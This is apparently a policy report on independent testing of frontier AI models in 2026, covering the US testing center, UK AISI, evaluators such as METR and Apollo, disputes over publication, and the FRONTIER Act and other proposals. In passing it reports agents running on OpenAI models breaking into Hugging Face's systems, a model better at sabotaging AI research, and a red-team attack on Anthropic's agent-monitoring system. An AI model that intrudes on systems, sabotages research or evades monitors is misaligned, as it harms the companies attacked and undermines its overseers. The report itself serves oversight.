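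The center's tests also seem to have had little effect on the biggest decisions of the year. The administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Anthropic had already held Mythos back because of cybersecurity risks (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so it was the kind of model the center existed to test. The center apparently tested the blocked Anthropic technology days before it went offline. But Transformer described the outcome as a contest for influence among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

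Officials are entitled to weigh other things besides a test, but here nobody even had to wait for the center's findings.

In August 2026 the administration told a few technology firms that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* described a worry that other firms might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The government has good reason to hide the details of some tests, since a published cyber test can help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But if the whole framework is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats all developers alike.

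Accounts of the center's budget differ. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. In November, AP gave only the $10 million a year. AP put UK AISI's budget at about eight times the center's, and Transformer put it at almost six times. Because the two outlets started from different figures for the center, their ratios imply similar budgets for UK AISI, about $80 million and almost $90 million.

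### Moving the center's staff closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. According to CNA's summary of the report, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time the White House removed Burns.

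AP's report in November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The two reports may describe a plan and its first step, or different things. Neither cites a published order, so it is unclear who could tell the center's staff to change or withhold a finding.

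Critics of the move told AP that the White House might politicize decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw the move as part of a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter, which would leave more of it to the executive's discretion and keep more of it secret.

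Others think the move could give the center more influence. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. Some of the people AP described also hoped the move would bring more prominence and perhaps more money.

The Mythos episode supports the hope that the move would give the center more influence, because the center had capable testers and the people making the decision apparently paid them little attention. But there is more evidence for the fear of control, since the White House had already removed a director and the administration had stopped the reports. The President's advisers could easily listen to the center more after the move while also letting it publish less.

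### What UK AISI can do without legal powers

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the American center, it has no regulatory powers of its own. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, to allow more time for a test or to delay a release. It can test what developers agree to supply, tell them what it finds, advise the rest of the government, and publish.

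Developers have cooperated with government evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI named both the British and the American institutes among the outside bodies it had worked with. Developers have a practical reason to cooperate, since UK AISI, the British institute, finds faults that they would rather fix before release. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. This is weak evidence about the American testers' skill, since they may have reported their findings privately. But it suggests that a government evaluator can earn some access by being useful. A developer that would rather not know about a fault can still refuse access.

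The institute also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. A finding about a model's hacking ability can therefore quickly reach people able to act on it, which is roughly what supporters of the American center's move hope for. But a British minister who disliked a finding could also intervene quickly, and no statute would stop the minister from replacing the institute's head or ending its publications.

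Some of the institute's results reach the public only through system cards, where the developer chooses how much to print. The institute publishes others itself, including how often models complete an attack on its simulated network. It has also run joint tests with institutes in other countries, starting with a pilot with the United States and Singapore in November 2024. An exercise in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and several languages, and one in July 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. The American center, renamed the month before, took no part in the July exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later exercise published by the network of institutes.

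### Third-party evaluators: what they can see, and for how long

A few small organizations do much of the private testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what models can do and reviews developers' safety claims. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their users. Irregular, a commercial firm then called Pattern Labs, tested the cyber skills of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The best-documented cases come from METR and Apollo, and most concern deception or general ability rather than cyberattacks. They are still relevant because a cyber evaluator needs similar access from the same developers.

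METR had good access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it worked under restrictive terms. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with its guardrails removed, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post. A company's lawyers have trade secrets to protect, but it is harder to see why its communications staff should approve an independent test result.

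OpenAI had also controlled the scope of an earlier review. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a criminal could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to do dangerous things. METR described the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and again had to approve METR's post. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and internal safety advisers. A narrow review can be useful to the company, but a reader may mistake it for a judgment on whether the model is safe.

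Developers have also given evaluators very little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that describes "razor-thin" deadlines. It also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing.

Too little time can spoil an investigation's result. One investigation in 2026 would have relied on incomplete records if it had ended after two days, as planned. In July of that year, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three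 visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

The team had access and time, but it also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) used these admissions to criticize the investigation. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the admissions came from the researchers themselves, and they show that an independent evaluator can still get things wrong.

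Evaluators also need a developer's employees to speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the firings, they could make other employees less willing to tell an evaluator that a log is missing.

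### Payment and other ties

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some private consultants for testing and that their pay did not depend on their findings. Other evaluators are unpaid. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms in both cases, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's invitation. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, refused payment for a pilot project at OpenAI in late 2026, but OpenAI is paying for computing power and providing devices and workspace.

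An evaluator can have a financial tie to a company that doesn't pay it for tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is one of four organizations that OpenAI chose as assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it is testing has a larger conflict of interest than one that earns a fee, and a contract that bans payment would not remove that conflict.

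Personal ties are harder to avoid. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. The government has the same problem, since the American center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. The test director needs a written waiver to hire an adviser who helped develop the weapon, but in AI the parties mostly set the rules themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its new assessors.

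### The 2026 dispute over who decides what to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside developers' offices and be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Evaluators then published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, setting out their minimum conditions: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

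In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had still been seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people who knew about the talks. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

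Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide on their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Initial caution with unfamiliar firms is understandable, but it gives the least freedom to new evaluators, which have the least reputation to lose and need clients the most.

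OpenAI said it did not seek a right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions. This would improve on the terms METR disclosed in October 2025 and June 2026, under which OpenAI's approval covered the whole post.

Reuters also saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in AI evaluation because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of a risk. For instance, an explanation of why a safeguard missed an intrusion may also reveal how the safeguard works.

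Kalkar and colleagues cite the Reuters article as evidence that tension over publishing already threatens the independence of embedded evaluation. Their paper relies on Reuters for its account of the negotiations, so it should not count as a second source on them. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, is also a critic quoted in the article and runs an organization that works in AI evaluation.

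The agreements that OpenAI announced in November were a compromise. They cover alignment, which is whether models behave as their developers intend, rather than cyber capability, but their publication terms are the most detailed that evaluators have disclosed. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

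A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a model can do damage before its release. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the staff whose work Transluce is assessing but still inside OpenAI's organization.

Apollo's agreement, which thezvi quotes, bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. It also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule helps keep gossip and misunderstandings out of print, but it also lets OpenAI withhold true information that only an employee could have revealed. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

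### A framework for judging who can evaluate independently

In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues offer a way to compare these arrangements. They define an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and results, and can report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and that their institution last long enough to continue the work.

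The framework has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence. Its most useful step is to divide power into *design authority*, which is control over what to test and how to test and score it, and *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computers, data, money and models that the test needs. The researchers judge independence by asking whether evaluators can choose what to test without the supplier's approval, publish without restriction, continue when new models come out, and run hostile tests without risking their access.

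They applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to the three joint exercises of the government institutes. Two of the projects had both kinds of authority and reached high independence. In projects where African researchers controlled the design but not the infrastructure, independence never rose above partial. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this pattern, since they count being able to run a test as part of independence. They had so few cases that they treat it as a documented pattern rather than a statistical result.

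The joint exercises are a better check on whether lack of money explains who got to run the tests, because most of the countries taking part were rich. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but according to the reports, the institute in charge ran them. Canada, though rich, did not run models in any of the exercises either, as far as the documents show, so lack of money is not the full explanation. The documents don't show whether Canada wanted to run them.

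The distinction fits private firms that test frontier models' cyber skills well, although none of these cases involves such a firm. METR chose how to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI decided whether METR got the model and in what form. Adan and colleagues call this combination "dependent innovation". A larger grant would not change this arrangement, because METR can't buy an unreleased model from a developer that refuses to share it. UK AISI is in a stronger position because it has public money and its own staff and test systems, but it depends on the same developers for models.

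### Evidence that pressure changed a finding

Whoever an evaluator depends on has the means to distort its findings, but there is much less evidence on whether anyone has done so.

The halt to the American center's reports in June 2026 did the clearest harm, because the public stopped getting the assessments. It suppressed them, but doesn't show that officials changed any results. The critics who spoke to AP worried about what the White House might do to the center's findings, and did not point to any it had altered.

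The report on the Hugging Face attack comes closest to evidence that a developer influenced an evaluator's findings. METR and Redwood said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. They said that, apart from those redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by those conclusions. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting the report.

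This admission is good evidence that dependence affects how evaluators write, because they had little to gain by making it. It is weaker evidence of distortion, since clearer writing is an improvement and a calmer tone may be more accurate. Readers would need the drafts to tell whether OpenAI's comments improved the report or only softened it.

METR has published something close to that for Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. It published both reviews and recommended that readers read the one on the original version. In May, METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automating research. Each pair of reviews has an appendix on the differences between them, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed after Anthropic revised its text.

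Evaluators have also published findings unfavorable to developers. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo also reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than previous models.

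These examples count in the evaluators' favor, but they cannot show how often other evaluators have softened or dropped a finding. A nondisclosure agreement can hide both the finding and any pressure on the evaluator. Outsiders know even less about cyber tests reported only in a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant.

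A developer can also mislead an evaluator without pressuring it. In an earlier review for Anthropic, METR had to assume that the company was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it admitted that its methods would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review. Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish could therefore unknowingly publish a wrong answer.

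## 2025 and 2026: laws and proposals for independent AI evaluators

As of 4 December 2026, no U.S. federal law required developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. An executive order invited developers to volunteer, three bills in Congress addressed the question, and a senator had published a framework with no accompanying bill. Several states had passed laws on private auditors, and the European Union had its own rules. Researchers had also proposed arrangements in which the developer would not both choose and pay its evaluators.

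| Federal measure | Who tests | Can a developer refuse? | After a bad result | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | National Security Agency and other agencies | Yes | No new power to block release | In force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The Commerce Department's center | Yes | Developer decides, unless another law applies | Approved by one House committee |
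| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | No | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations | In committee |
| Cantwell framework | Government and private testers | No | Undecided | No bill text |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal license | The largest developers cannot | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | In committee, while one sponsor rewrites it |

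Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. President Trump, who prefers voluntary measures, will still be able to veto bills they pass.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Less than two weeks before he signed the executive order, Trump postponed a White House ceremony because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The final version lets developers choose whether to take part in federal vetting.

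The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, administers the tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes them as classified benchmarks. Agencies use them to measure a model's cyber skills and decide how much skill makes it a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

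The order sets a maximum of 30 days, which would allow a serious investigation, but a developer in a hurry could offer five.

The NSA knows more than most evaluators about how real attackers work, but outsiders can't check whether its secret benchmarks are any good. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The administration has kept its framework for reviews private, so the public can't see the rules for using the benchmarks either.

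Participation may also be less voluntary than it looks, because a developer might hesitate to decline the invitation after the export controls on Anthropic's models.

### A legal basis for the American center

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the Commerce Department's testing center a basis in law, which it now lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action.

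The center would still need developers' consent to evaluate their models. The committee's text of 16 June (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for voluntary agreements under which the center would run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national and economic security, including cyber risks. The act would make the center harder to abolish but would not give it a right of access to models.

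It would also authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the center's 2026 appropriation but about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money each year.

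### Reviews that developers could not refuse

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make NSA reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a developer would have to give the agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

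The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

The deadline protects developers from an agency that delays a model for months, which matters when a competitor may release something similar within weeks. But if the agency is too weak to finish in time, the model is approved by default. A government could help a favored developer without overruling the testers, by leaving them short of staff and letting the 60 days run out. The developer could also try to use up the time by supplying a faulty copy of the model or answering questions slowly, unless the rules paused the deadline until it had delivered everything.

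Gottheimer argued that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about attacks on power grids or military networks, where a good test may draw on classified knowledge. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use the skills it finds in a model as well as guard against them. It keeps most of its work secret, so the public would probably learn little about a bad result. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

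Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would divide testing between the government and private groups. Under her framework of 7 October 2026, the standards agency NIST would set standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and both groups would test the models continuously. A committee aide suggested to Roll Call that officials with national security expertise might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The aide did not assign tests of cyber skills to either group, and both could plausibly do them.

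Cantwell's framework would require independent auditors to verify that a developer met the federal standards before it released a covered model, MeriTalk reported, and developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they needed. This would be a stronger check on release than any in the FRONTIER Act. But the framework is not yet a bill, and Cantwell has left enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties, for later negotiation. She may be able to write a bill soon, because she chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025 and could chair it again under the new majority.

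### The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers with a federal license

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal, and under it private organizations would do most of the checking.

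A developer's duties under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depend on its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model, including its own risk assessments, no later than the day of release.
- Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it.
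- Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The annual auditor checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is difficult to apply because the developer supplies most of the forecasts of benefits, and a high enough forecast could outweigh almost any risk.

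The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and help with cyber weapons when that help isn't publicly available. It would not include a model that helped a thousand criminals each steal $2 million in separate attacks, although the total would be $2 billion. A verifier could still report such a finding, but its legal duties would not cover it.

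The developer would choose and pay both the auditor and the verifier. The developer and its annual auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the auditor's findings. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding for verifiers, but a verifier would still want to be hired again.

The verifier would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would have a legal right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and would have to describe any important limits on that access. Its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally, which Transluce could not write about under its agreement with OpenAI.

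The developer would have to post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, explaining what kind of material it had removed and why. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask the Under Secretary to review whether a redaction went too far. Section 5 of the bill gives the verifier no right to publish anything, and it exempts reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

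After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to send the verifier a plan for responding, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. The bill would fine a developer for not answering but not expressly for rejecting the advice, though the Under Secretary could write rules that require some corrections. The developer would not have to wait for the report before release.

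If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, but would not have to. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which might prevent a repeat of the contest around the President over the Anthropic models.

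Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report faults in writing, though they might also list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. But the bill would also make them immune from most lawsuits, which would remove one of the usual penalties for careless auditing. Without that immunity, however, few organizations might accept the job, because a single missed fault could ruin them.

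Commerce Secretaries could also put pressure on verifiers. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licenses, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary could revoke a license because new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. AI changes every few months, so an official could make that claim about almost any verifier. The bill orders GAO to report each year on how independent the verifiers are, so Congress might learn of such pressure.

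The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) noted. Trahan was then rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a new version that would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors and would override only less strict state laws. The July version would have blocked states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reports.

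### State laws and the European code

Illinois has the strongest of the state laws. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developers. As worded, the law calls for an audit of compliance with its requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so an auditor could complete the work without testing whether the model can break into a network.

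California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but not developers. SB 813 lets a state agency designate organizations that show expertise, independence and documented methods as verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Designation could help an insurer or a hospital tell a serious evaluator from a poor one. It does little for an evaluator under pressure from a developer, because the developer can still hire a different evaluator or none at all.

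Connecticut started a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers, and a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. This may persuade companies to volunteer, but it also makes a favorable report worth money to them, which gives them a reason to look for a lenient verifier.

In Europe, the main rule on outside testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests. Here too, the developer picks the evaluator. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exemption is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a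 reason not to search hard.

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The power is therefore suited more to investigations than to routine testing before release.

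### Promises by developers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could comply and still have great freedom to choose its auditor and what the auditor examines.

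Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue for this arrangement and describe how it should work. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They could examine running systems, read internal documents and question staff, usually in the developer's offices, where the company can better protect its secrets.

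Embedded evaluators can examine dangers that a test before release would miss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule about release would not have applied to them. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's staff might have found them with similar effort. METR's later investigation at OpenAI had less access, since the evaluators could not question the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly.

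Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers if the redactions affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body and eventually, as a last resort, to a government agency.

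The paper points out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But American inspectors in those industries have a legal right to be there, while an embedded AI evaluator needs the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw unless the contract prevents it. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to see things as the staff do. Rotating them would help, but it would remove people just as they have learned how the company works.

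Some outside evaluation will be commercial. Anthropic joined with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, prefers flexible arrangements in which developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, depending on the model and the risk. Some of the work it has in mind would be valuable, such as checking whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real attack skills or only puzzle-solving. The Forum is also right that results are hard to compare because the field has no agreed technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason to develop standards, but it doesn't explain why developers should decide how much scrutiny they get in the meantime.

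### Standards written by evaluators and researchers

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, wrote a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared standard helps a small nonprofit negotiate with a developer, because it can point to terms that other evaluators also expect. The standard works only if evaluators keep to it, since a developer can otherwise hire one that asks for less.

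In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can prove. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more private information and takes less on trust. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Such a label would have been useful for METR's reviews, in which METR had to explain in its own words that it was assuming good faith.

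Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the assumptions behind it, and a finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds, for instance because the developer has changed the model or removed a filter.

To keep auditors honest, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit with power to withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

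Kalkar and colleagues deal more closely with disagreements between the evaluator and the company. The evaluator would write down its questions, methods and data requests before testing, and a separate oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. If the company refused a request, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacked the data could issue a finding of insufficient evidence. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise benefit from withholding records if readers took the absence of a bad finding for a good one.

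Evaluators would send the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and publish a statement of the overall result, its limits and exactly what they had tested. A panel of other evaluators, paid from a protected reserve in a common fund, could review disputed findings. These procedures would protect a careful evaluator, but they require several new institutions. A developer could also use each procedure to delay a finding until after release, so strict deadlines would be essential.

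Kalkar and colleagues mainly criticize the current laws for concentrating on catastrophic risks from a few developers and neglecting the companies, agencies and people who use AI every day. For cyber risks, these two concerns overlap. A hospital needs to know whether the assistant it bought can be tricked into leaking patient records, and a test of the underlying model before release will not show this.

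### Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer

Most of these plans let the developer choose its own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors would then no longer need to please a developer to get their next job.

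The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' expertise and independence, and that Congress should therefore have the agencies oversee private auditors rather than do the testing themselves. But a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure, and an administration could use it to keep a critical auditor away from a favored company. Choosing among qualified auditors by lot would make that harder, since officials would have to change the list of qualified auditors, not just one assignment. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because the developers that most need an audit may stay out.

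The best causal evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

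The researchers took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

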